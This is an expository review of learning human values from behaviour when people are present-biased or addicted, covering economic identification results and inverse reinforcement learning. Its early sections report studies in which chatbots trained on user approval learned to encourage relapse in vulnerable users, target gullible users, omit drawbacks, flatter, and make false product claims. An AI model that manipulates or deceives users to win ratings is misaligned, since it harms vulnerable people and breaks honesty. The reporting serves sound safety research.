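In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from the approval of people struggling with temptation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these, and repeated the process.

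In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as smoking, drinking, gambling or drug use, and said they strongly wanted to give in. They rated the chatbot highly if it supported this. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot stopped discussing the harm and started encouraging users to give in.

In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as trying a cigarette. Williams and colleagues assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and then rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. They call this setup unrealistic, but it resembles a young smoker's first cigarette, which brings pleasure long before harm.

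Most people in therapy would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom approved of harmful replies. The chatbot could read notes on each user's background and character. Even when just 2% of users approved of harmful replies, it learned to give them such replies while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

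Pedro, a simulated user, is a 45-year-old restaurant owner who has lost custody of his children through methamphetamine use. He has been clean for three days, but he is exhausted and fears losing his job. He has some of the drug left and asks the chatbot whether a small amount would get him through the week, adding that he could quit again after payday. His problem and message are the same in both versions, but the notes describing him differ. When the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it tells him to take the drug and calls quitting after payday a great idea. When they describe him as willing to examine how his addiction affects his family, the same chatbot praises his three days clean and suggests looking for other ways to cope.

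Pedro plans to quit after payday, as a naive present-biased person would. He had already begun to quit, so a chatbot that helped him follow through would have told him to stay clean. The trained chatbot instead endorsed the delay because users like him had rewarded it for doing so.

The chatbot learned to tell users apart even when the notes didn't say who was gullible. In one variation, the notes differed only in that users who rewarded harmful replies liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour. Larger models from another developer, Google, also learned harmful behaviour when trained this way.

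Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even at up to three-quarters of the training material. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations often helped, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. Standard tests were also unreliable as a safeguard. When 2% of users gave harmful feedback, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

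The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would approve of harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what happens when a chatbot is trained on such approval, but not how often real people with addictions would give it. The chatbot formed no explicit estimate of what Pedro wanted, and the training method was not Bradley–Terry. Williams and colleagues argue that the method is not the cause, and that any system that maximises imperfect feedback will face the same incentive. They say feedback is imperfect partly because people can approve of a reply before its harm appears.

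### Evidence from real users

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, which it believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

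OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Experiments give more direct evidence that people like replies that may not serve them well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants still rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, according to the paper's 2025 preprint. A reward model trained on those ratings would give sycophantic replies higher scores.

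Some developers train models directly on usage, as developers of recommender systems have long done. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots with personalities for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators judged which replies were more engaging, and Meta used Bradley–Terry models to turn these judgements into rewards. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them.

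The team also tried to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up or keep the user talking longer, but decided these predictions were too easy to exploit as direct rewards. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, when flattery is common, so a chatbot could earn approval by flattering them. In one version, the reward model's scores rose sharply while usage fell by 2.9%, and the team then limited how far later versions could push the score.

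These precautions help keep the reward model in line with engagement, but they cannot show whether people are glad to be so engaged. If a user developed a habit they wished to break, a week-long test would count it as a success.

Regret sometimes appears in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to believe false things or to hand over personal decisions and moral judgements. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

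The pattern changed when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Ratings of these conversations were well below average. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it immediately or that "it wasn't me". This fits the idea that people approve of some help before they act on it and regret it afterwards, but the comparison is partly circular because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret. Users who had come to believe something false, mostly without realising it, still gave above-average ratings.

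Sharma and colleagues also tested whether this approval carried over into a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting for higher scores did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The reward model, which was trained on broader standards than users' ratings, neither simply copied the users' bias nor corrected it.

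## Does building present bias into the learner correct the inference?

A noise-based learner misreads the smoker because its behavioural model doesn't account for people who keep breaking their own plans. Evans and colleagues added such people to the model by allowing for hyperbolic discounting. Their learner estimates how biased a person is and what the person values together.

### A model of someone who gives in

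The model describes a person by their utility function U, their beliefs about the world, the strength of their discounting k, their noise α, and their type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). From these it works out how good each action looks. For action a in situation s, seen from d steps away, the expected utility is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The first term is what the action itself brings, reduced by hyperbolic discounting. The second is the value of everything that follows, with s′ as the next situation and a′ as the next action. The formula refers to itself, so a computer follows the plan step by step to its end. The person then acts with some noise:

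P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, 0))

The delay here is zero because the person is choosing now. Naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they predict their next action, a′. A naive person assumes they will choose it with a delay of d + 1, which is how the choice looks from today. A sophisticated person predicts it with a delay of 0, because the choice will be immediate when they make it.

To infer values, the learner runs the model backwards:

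P(U, beliefs, k, α, type | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, beliefs, k, α, type) × prior

Evans and colleagues gave each quantity a uniform prior over a range and checked every combination on a grid. The learner therefore assigns a probability to each joint explanation, such as "values the café highly and discounts steeply".

### The café and the donut shop

Alice is walking to lunch. She can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a donut chain. One branch is close to where she starts, and the other is on the shortest route to the café. Alice heads for the café but stops to eat at the second donut shop. This is a poor route whatever she wants, since a donut lover would have gone to the nearer branch. Beth, whose preferences are similar, takes a longer route that avoids the second shop and eats at the café.

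Each restaurant in the model has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting but still a bad choice. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −7 a step later, and a café meal is worth 0 on arrival and X a step later. The donut shops are two and three steps from the start, and the café is five steps away by the direct route or seven by the detour.

| Alice's position | Nearer donut shop | Donut shop on the route | Café, direct route |
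|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.58 | 1.10 | X/7 |
| At the door of the second donut shop | – | 6.5 | X/4 |

If Alice is naive, she sets out for the café only if X is above about 11, and gives in only if X is below 26. A donut is worth 3 in total, so she much prefers the café even though she ate a donut. For Beth, the detour is worth X/9, so she takes it only if X is above about 14. X must also be below 26, because otherwise she could have trusted herself to walk past the shop.

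The real learner isn't given k or the donut's value, and it has to account for other explanations. Alice may choose almost at random, prefer the second branch, or not have known that the first one was open. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on her route without realising it was closed.

### Two donuts and one café meal

Evans and colleagues then showed their learner three trips by the same person, who ate donuts on the first and last and went to the café on the second. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that this person prefers the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise.

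The evidence for the café is that on the second trip the person took Beth's detour, which makes little sense for someone who likes donuts best. But a probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1. Three trips are too few to rule out that the person acts nearly at random and might take any route. When the researchers used a prior that made such randomness less likely, the probability rose, so the conclusion depends partly on an assumption the designers chose.

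The record shows only whether the smoker had a cigarette each evening. A consistent plan and present bias both predict smoking on 90% of evenings, so a learner that starts undecided between them is still undecided after 100 evenings. This is better than a noise-based learner, which would by then be almost certain that the smoker wants to smoke, because an undecided system has a reason to ask before it orders cigarettes. To tell whether the smoker is following a consistent plan or is present-biased, it would need evidence such as the smoker walking home the long way to avoid the tobacconist.

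### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Nobody can check the learner's answer against a person's true values, so Evans and colleagues compared it with human judgement. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by Alice's or Beth's walk. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

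In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. This time they were not shown the earlier trips or told that the walker knew which places were open. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The learner also ranked temptation below these two explanations, because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

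In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% (plus or minus 7) judged that the person preferred the café. That margin includes an even split, so the result is only weak evidence that people favour the café. It does suggest that many of them considered more than the count of two donuts to one café meal.

Agreement with onlookers is a limited test because onlookers can be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues list a better standard as a priority for later work.

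### When the bias is a different one

The learner can infer only the biases its designers listed, and they did not list cue-triggered smoking. Suppose cues make the smoker smoke on 90% of evenings. The learner is given the pleasure (6), the harm (10) and α (2.2), but it can model only present bias. It fits the record by inferring that the smoker gives the future half weight, and it correctly infers that the smoker would be better off abstaining.

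The learner then recommends the wrong help. It estimates that smoking is ahead by 1 each evening, so it predicts that a fine of 2 would put smoking behind by 1 and cut it from 90% of evenings to 10%. If people in the hot mode ignore prices, as Bernheim and Rangel assume, the smoker will smoke as often as before and pay the fine, losing 6 instead of 4 each time. Putting the lighter away would have worked, but the learner would miss this because its discounting depends only on delay, and the delay is the same whether or not the lighter is in view. It would treat the difference between those evenings as noise.

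A learner that models present bias can still be misled if it assumes the wrong version of that bias, as Peysakhovich's dieters showed, and other habits may need different models. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes online platform users who decide whether to start a session with their deliberate system 2, while their automatic system 1 determines how long it lasts. If that is right, a learner can treat a user's decision to open the app as evidence of what they value, but not the three hours they then spend on it.

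### Learning the bias from data

The learner could instead work out how a person plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) motivates this with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that could explain the late nights only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

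Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turned their values into actions in small mazes. They then searched for the values that would make the network reproduce each person's behaviour. This cannot work without further assumptions, because different values combined with a different way of planning can always produce the same behaviour. They therefore tried two versions. In one, the learner was given the person's true values in 7,000 mazes and had to infer them in 1,000 others. In the other, it started from the assumption that people plan nearly optimally, which was then adjusted.

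They scored each method by how much of the available reward a planner would collect if it acted on the inferred values. Averaged over all the simulated people, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, the first version scored about 90% and the second about 85%. The same network scored 80% when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67% when trained to assume perfect rationality.

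However, the network was imprecise. Shah and colleagues also tested an exact planning formula that assumed rationality. For simulated present-biased people who made no random errors, the formula scored 96 to 97%, while the network that had learned from known values scored 91 to 92%. They concluded that imprecision lowered the network's score more than learning the bias raised it. But the formula did badly on some other simulated people and averaged only 72%, so the result depends on whom the system observes.

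A model of rational choice could do well in the mazes because most people eventually reached the best location, and the learner had to do little more than identify it. But a daily smoker may never reach the outcome they value most. Both assumptions are also doubtful for addiction. Whether addicts choose near-optimally is the point in dispute, and a learner that knew someone's values in other areas, such as food or travel, could use them only if the person had the same bias there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

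### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Two years later, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a learner could gain by modelling a bias perfectly. They simulated people who departed from rational planning in eight ways, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise. For most of these biases, at some strengths, a learner that knew the bias inferred values better from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

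In the smoker example, a consistent planner who gets a pleasure of 6 from a cigarette abstains whether the later harm is 10 or 20, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish the two. Someone who gives the future half weight counts those harms as 5 and 10, so they smoke if the harm is 10 and abstain if it is 20. If they smoke, a learner that knows about the half weight can infer that the harm is below 12.

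In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues had the learner work out which of four sets of values a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they valued, so the learner gained almost no information. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the learner recovered about half of the information it needed.

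Treating a biased person's errors as random noise was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. A model of the bias often did better than the noise model, even when it specified only the type of bias and not its strength, or used a slightly different form of short-sightedness from the person's.

This supports putting present bias on the list even if nobody knows a smoker's exact β. It is less clear that the advantage would hold outside the simulations, in which the learner considered at most a few dozen possible sets of values. Skalse and Abate later proved that without such a shortlist, a non-exponential discounter's behaviour generally leaves their values too uncertain to work out what a consistent planner with the same values would do.

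### Asking after the outcome

A developer can also ask people for their judgement later instead of modelling the bias. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to chatbots that give advice. Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence the guess. In one example, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely says that two of the televisions have it.

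In hindsight simulation, a language model plays a user who talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulated user rates the chatbot only after the simulation reveals whether the product met the user's needs. That outcome does not depend on how the chatbot described the product, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, and tested the shopping version on 200 people.

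| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate approval can hide bad advice. But the shoppers had false information, while most smokers know that smoking is harmful and discount the harm because it is far in the future.

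A smoker's answer would depend on when they were asked. The morning after a cigarette, the harm is still decades off. A smoker who counts last night's pleasure of 6 in full but gives the harm of 10 half weight would approve of smoking, since 6 − 5 = +1. Decades later, hindsight can be biased in the opposite direction, because the harm counts in full and the pleasure is a distant memory. If the smoker gave that memory half weight, they would regret even a cigarette that brought a pleasure of 12 and a harm of 10, since 6 − 10 = −4.

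The simulation must also predict what people will do. Pedro, the simulated methamphetamine user, said he could quit again after payday. If the simulation showed him quitting as planned, the outcome would look harmless and the chatbot would get a good rating for telling him to take the drug. Hindsight simulation would protect him only if its language model predicted that he would break his plan.

### Language models as interpreters

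Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who smoke and wish they didn't, so they might recognise weakness of will without being given a formula for it. They could also suggest explanations that no designer had listed, as the people in the second donut experiment did.

Early tests were discouraging. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what humans had done.

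The models did much better at matching people's interpretations of other people. When GPT-4o inferred someone's preferences from 47 examples of that person choosing between sets of objects, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with human inferences. Liu and colleagues explain that people also tend to assume that others act rationally. The donut experiments, in which people readily mentioned temptation, appear to conflict with this, but choosing between sets of objects involves little temptation, so the task could not show whether the models would recognise it.

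These models were from 2024, and later ones may differ. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) found that as models become larger or more advanced, their own answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. This suggests that newer models have picked up more of the pattern, although answering as people do is not the same as understanding someone else's bias.

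A model may also exaggerate present bias. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers told Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer as a heroin user, and it chose $20 today over $400 in a week. That is a far stronger present bias than experiments with money find on average. The choice is also weak evidence of what the model knew about addiction, because without the heroin persona it still chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

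A model's own attitude to time can affect how it interprets other people. For example, a patient model might see weakness of will in anyone who spends money today. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts could make reasoning models favour later rewards, but the models only partly adapted their choices to different people.

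How developers test such systems also matters. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tests whether a model's recommendations match the preferences revealed by a user's choices. By that standard, helping the smoker quit would count as a mistake.

Some recommender systems now try to separate impulses from lasting preferences. *CALMRec* (Zhan, 2026) uses a language model to turn a user's feedback into a short-term memory, a long-term memory, and a third memory for behaviour that the system's own recommendations caused. In three tests, it scored 6 to 8% higher than the best alternative on a measure of long-term value. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that ask users about their long-term intentions to tell passing curiosity from lasting preferences.

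Separating short-term from long-term patterns helps with a passing impulse, but a smoking habit can last for decades. A system that sorted behaviour by duration would classify the smoking as a lasting preference and last week's decision to quit as a short-term one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how a personalised model should handle patterns that users show but might not endorse on reflection.

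## Can behaviour alone separate a rational addict from a biased one?

A learner could watch the smoker for a thousand evenings without finding out which of the three accounts is true, because all of them predict a cigarette on 90% of evenings. It needs to see choices for which the accounts make different predictions.

### Choosing tomorrow's cigarette tonight

Suppose the smoker has to decide each evening whether to have a cigarette the next evening, and cannot change the decision later. To a consistent planner, smoking tomorrow is worth 6 − 5 = +1, the same as smoking tonight, so the planner chooses it 90% of the time. To a present-biased smoker, as shown earlier, smoking tomorrow looks worth −2. With α at 2.2, the formula for noisy choice gives a 1/(1 + e^4.4) chance of choosing it, or about 1%. If cues cause the smoking, a smoker who decides in advance, with no cue nearby, always chooses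 to abstain.

Present bias and cues thus predict almost the same advance choices but different behaviour if someone hides the lighter. The present-biased smoker still sees smoking as worth +1 at the moment of choice and smokes as often as before, while the cue-driven smoker stops.

| Account | Ordinary evening | Chosen the evening before | Evening without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent plan | 90% | 90% | 90% |
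| Present bias | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| Cue | 90% | 0% | 0% |

A few such choices are more informative than years of consumption. Each time the smoker declines tomorrow's cigarette, the odds of present bias over a consistent plan rise by a factor of about 10, so three refusals in a row raise them by a factor of nearly 1,000. The result doesn't depend on the exact noise level because, whatever the value of α, a consistent planner who smokes on most evenings also chooses tomorrow's cigarette most of the time.

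The two tests together can even help identify smokers who fit Laibson's theory, in which a cue makes going without a cigarette miserable. In the earlier example, when there is a cue, such a smoker gets −6 from smoking and −8 from abstaining. If they expect a cue on 90% of evenings, they value a cigarette tomorrow at −5.8 and no cigarette at −7.2. They therefore choose the cigarette in advance, as a consistent planner would, but abstain on evenings without a cue. This reasoning fails if knowing that no cigarettes are available weakens the craving, as it seemed to for the flight attendants.

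Circumstances also have to stay the same between the two choices. Someone who declines tomorrow's cigarette because of a hospital appointment has not reversed a plan. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) makes this point about an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Present bias could explain these choices, but so could a change over time in a consistent person's taste for apples.

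### Why refusing a commitment proves little

Paying for a lock that keeps tomorrow's cigarettes out of reach is different from choosing whether to smoke tomorrow, because the lock's value depends on what the smoker expects to do without it.

A sophisticated present-biased smoker expects a 90% chance of smoking tomorrow and today counts that as a loss of 2, so the lock is worth up to 1.8 to them. A naive smoker has the same preferences but expects only about a 1% chance of departing from today's plan, so the lock is worth about 0.02. A consistent planner has no use for the lock, since it would take away something they want.

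If the lock costs 0.5, both the naive smoker and the consistent planner refuse it. A learner that took this refusal as contentment would be wrong about naive smokers, whom O'Donoghue and Rabin expect present bias to harm most. Directly asking naive smokers to choose tomorrow's outcome avoids the problem, because they plan to abstain.

Accepting a lock is not conclusive either, because with the same noise as before, about 12 in 100 consistent planners would accept a free one by mistake. Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, cite a similar criticism of field experiments, which is that they typically offer commitment once, so a person's answer may reflect only their circumstances that day.

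### Knowing that smoking is a loss, but not how large

Suppose the learner has seen enough ordinary evenings and advance choices to conclude that the smoker is present-biased. It now knows that smoking looks worth +1 at the moment of choice and −2 the evening before:

pleasure − β × harm = 1

β × (pleasure − harm) = −2

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many answers fit.

| Weight on the future (β) | Pleasure | Later harm | Net value of smoking |
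|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 17.5 | −2.5 |

In every row, smoking leaves the smoker worse off by their own long-run judgment. But a treatment that causes the smoker discomfort of 3 an evening is worth having in the first two rows and not in the third. The learner therefore needs a separate estimate of β to give good advice.

### Why sales and price data rarely settle it

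Economists have tried to obtain such an estimate from ordinary purchases. In its general form, the demand equation from rational addiction theory relates current consumption to consumption and prices in the periods before and after. Piccoli and Tiezzi added quasi-hyperbolic discounting and got an equation with exactly the same terms, so a good fit to the data cannot show that smokers are consistent. The terms are the same because a naive person expects to carry out today's plan, and so solves the same kind of planning problem as a consistent person.

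The sizes of the effects still contain some information. If smokers are consistent, the effect of next year's price should be δ times the effect of last year's, and the same ratio should hold for consumption. Piccoli and Tiezzi used the extra information in the general equation to test consistent planning against naive present bias in a panel of Russian smokers and did not reject consistent planning.

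That is weak support for the consistent-plan account. Prices in neighbouring periods tend to move together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate, and a test with imprecise estimates can easily miss a real bias. The method also gives only an upper limit for β, and it does not cover sophisticated smokers, whose behaviour economists have to model as a game between present and future selves.

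### When individual choices do reveal present bias

Records of individual choices are more detailed than sales data, but Abbring and colleagues prove that for any values of β and δ, some utility function reproduces the choices exactly. Because β = 1 always fits, nobody can rule out a consistent plan without further assumptions.

The usual remedy is to find something that changes a person's future without changing how much they enjoy today's options. For a smoker, this might be a tax that has been announced but is not yet in force. How strongly the smoker responds then shows how much weight they give to the next period.

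That weight is the product βδ, which present bias and ordinary impatience can produce equally well:

| | Now | Next period | Period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly present bias (β = 0.5, δ = 0.9) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Mostly impatience (β = 0.9, δ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

The two people differ only from the third period on, so Abbring and colleagues need at least three periods, along with two such restrictions on utility. They show that, except in some special cases, only a finite number of pairs of β and δ can then fit a sophisticated person's choices. In their simplest example, only one pair fits.

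Even then, real data may not be good enough to separate β from δ. Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ precisely but not its two parts, because β and δ play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. They had the same difficulty with margarine purchases, even though the prices of rival brands gave them thousands of usable comparisons. They suggest looking instead for direct evidence of reversed preferences, or for people's willingness to restrict their own later choices.

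A deadline can also help. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that changes in a sophisticated person's choices over a limited number of periods can determine β, δ and the utilities. Alice's deadline had a similar effect, but smokers seldom have one.

Naive people are harder to study with these methods. Fang and Wang, in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, found signs of present bias and naivety in women's decisions about having a mammogram. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof behind the method was incorrect, although Abbring and colleagues think the model itself may still be sound. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, a study of insecticide-treated bed nets in rural India, estimates that a little over two-thirds of its sample were time-inconsistent. Its method can identify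 the preferences of consistent and sophisticated people exactly, but those of naive people only within a range.

### Does addiction itself make the problem easier?

An addict's past choices affect how much they enjoy present ones, and Schiraldi and Levy show that an economist can use this effect to work out the discount factor δ of a person who discounts exponentially. This requires that choices from at least two periods back still matter. The economist also needs one option whose value doesn't depend on certain past choices, and some knowledge of how another part of the person's utility varies with the past. Becker and Murphy's addictive stock could meet the first condition because it declines gradually, but a model in which only last night's cigarette affects tonight's withdrawal would not.

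Separating β from δ requires much more. In Schiraldi and Levy's proof, the person is sophisticated and has at least four options, and the options available now depend on choices up to three periods back. One option must commit the person permanently from the next period, and another must leave them free for a while before committing them permanently. For example, a smoker might be able to smoke, abstain, enter a lifelong smoke-free programme tomorrow, or sign up for one that starts next month.

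Few smokers face such a menu. This second proof also assumes that past choices change which options are available but not how much the person enjoys them, which rules out tolerance and reinforcement. It therefore doesn't apply directly to someone who is both present-biased and addicted in Becker and Murphy's sense.

### When the learner already knows how a person discounts

Skalse and Abate prove that even a learner that knew a person's exact discounting could fail to work out what would be best for that person. Besides naive and sophisticated agents, they consider a resolute one, which makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it even when its preferences change. With exponential discounting, all three behave alike.

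In the earlier gym example, the resolute agent joins and exercises, while the naive one joins and then goes home. The sophisticated agent never joins.

Now imagine that a learner watches someone join and go home, and knows that this person is naive and has exactly the hyperbolic weights of that example (1, 1/2 and 1/3). At least two sets of values explain what it sees:

| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefit |
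|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | +30 |
| Likes having a membership | +1 | −1 | 0 |

For both people, joining looks worth +1 beforehand, and exercising looks worth −1 once they are at the gym. They would therefore behave identically however long the learner watched, even if both made random errors. Without discounting, though, the first person would gain 13 by joining and exercising, while the second would do best to join and stay at home. A system that served people's long-term interests should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone.

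Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity arises in almost any setting where actions affect what happens next. Whatever the person's true values are, another set of values would produce the same behaviour under the person's own discounting, but a different best course of action for an exponential discounter. The result holds for all three types of agent, even with unlimited data. The main exception is when both kinds of discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present.

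The same ambiguity is less harmful when people discount exponentially and the learner knows the rate. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the standard result that behaviour then determines the reward function up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation. For example, an observer could add 5 points to a smoker's reward for becoming smoke-free and subtract them on a relapse, adjusting for the delay. These changes cancel out for an exponential discounter, so every plan keeps its rank. They generally don't cancel for a hyperbolic discounter, because the relative weight of the gain and the loss depends on how far away they are.

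Extra knowledge can narrow the possibilities. Most observers would doubt, for example, that someone joined a gym just to own a membership card. The smoker's choices the evening before are so informative partly because the example assumes that a cigarette brings the same pleasure and harm every evening. Rawat and Rust also report a 2024 finding that watching people with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. To apply this to smoking, a learner would need data on patient and impatient smokers who value cigarettes equally, and the information that they do.

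### How much can a slightly wrong model mislead?

In practice, the learner would have to estimate a person's discounting, and its estimate would be at least slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how such errors affect the inferred values. It measures the effect on a scale from 0, where the true and inferred values rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways.

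For exponential discounters, they prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, because large amounts in the present and future may almost balance. Suppose a habit later causes harm worth 1,000. Changing the weight on that harm from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the value of the habit by 10, which is ten times the net gain of 1 inferred from the smoker's record. A small error about how actions lead to outcomes, such as how quickly an addiction builds up, can have as large an effect.

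An error in α, by contrast, does not change how the learner ranks the options, provided that noise is the smoker's only departure from rationality. A learner that thinks the smoker's choices are noisier than they are will misjudge only how strongly the smoker prefers one option to another.

These are worst cases, because Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. They note that a learner with fewer candidate reward functions might avoid the problem. This helps explain why Chan, Critch and Dragan's simulated learners, which had only a few, could do well with an approximate model of a bias. It is still unknown whether hyperbolic discounters pose the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate raised the question in this paper and listed it again as future work in their study of non-exponential discounting.

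### Any behaviour fits any set of values

All these methods assume something about how a person turns values into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which can be any rule for turning a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They also suppose the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help.

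Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

Take a smoker who smokes whenever there is a cue and abstains otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann's simplest pairs would explain this as follows:

- The smoker values nothing, and the planner produces this pattern regardless.
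- The smoker values exactly what they do. Smoking after a cue and abstaining without one are worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the smoker always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The smoker hates exactly what they do. The same actions are worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and the smoker always takes the worst action available.

Scientists normally rule out absurd explanations like these by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs need only a few more lines of code than the behaviour does, so they are nearly as simple as any pair that fits can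 be.

Simplicity cannot even show whether something is good or bad for the person. In any pair that fits the behaviour, one can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple. A smoker who skilfully pursues cigarettes because they like them behaves the same as one who pursues cigarettes because they dislike them.

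Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

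### Attempts to escape the result

One proposal is to penalise explanations that take a long time to compute. This seems to count against the second absurd pair, because its planner has to check every action against the person's whole pattern of behaviour. But a slightly longer program can recognise this special case and skip the checking. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around it by using one pair for half of all situations and another for the rest.

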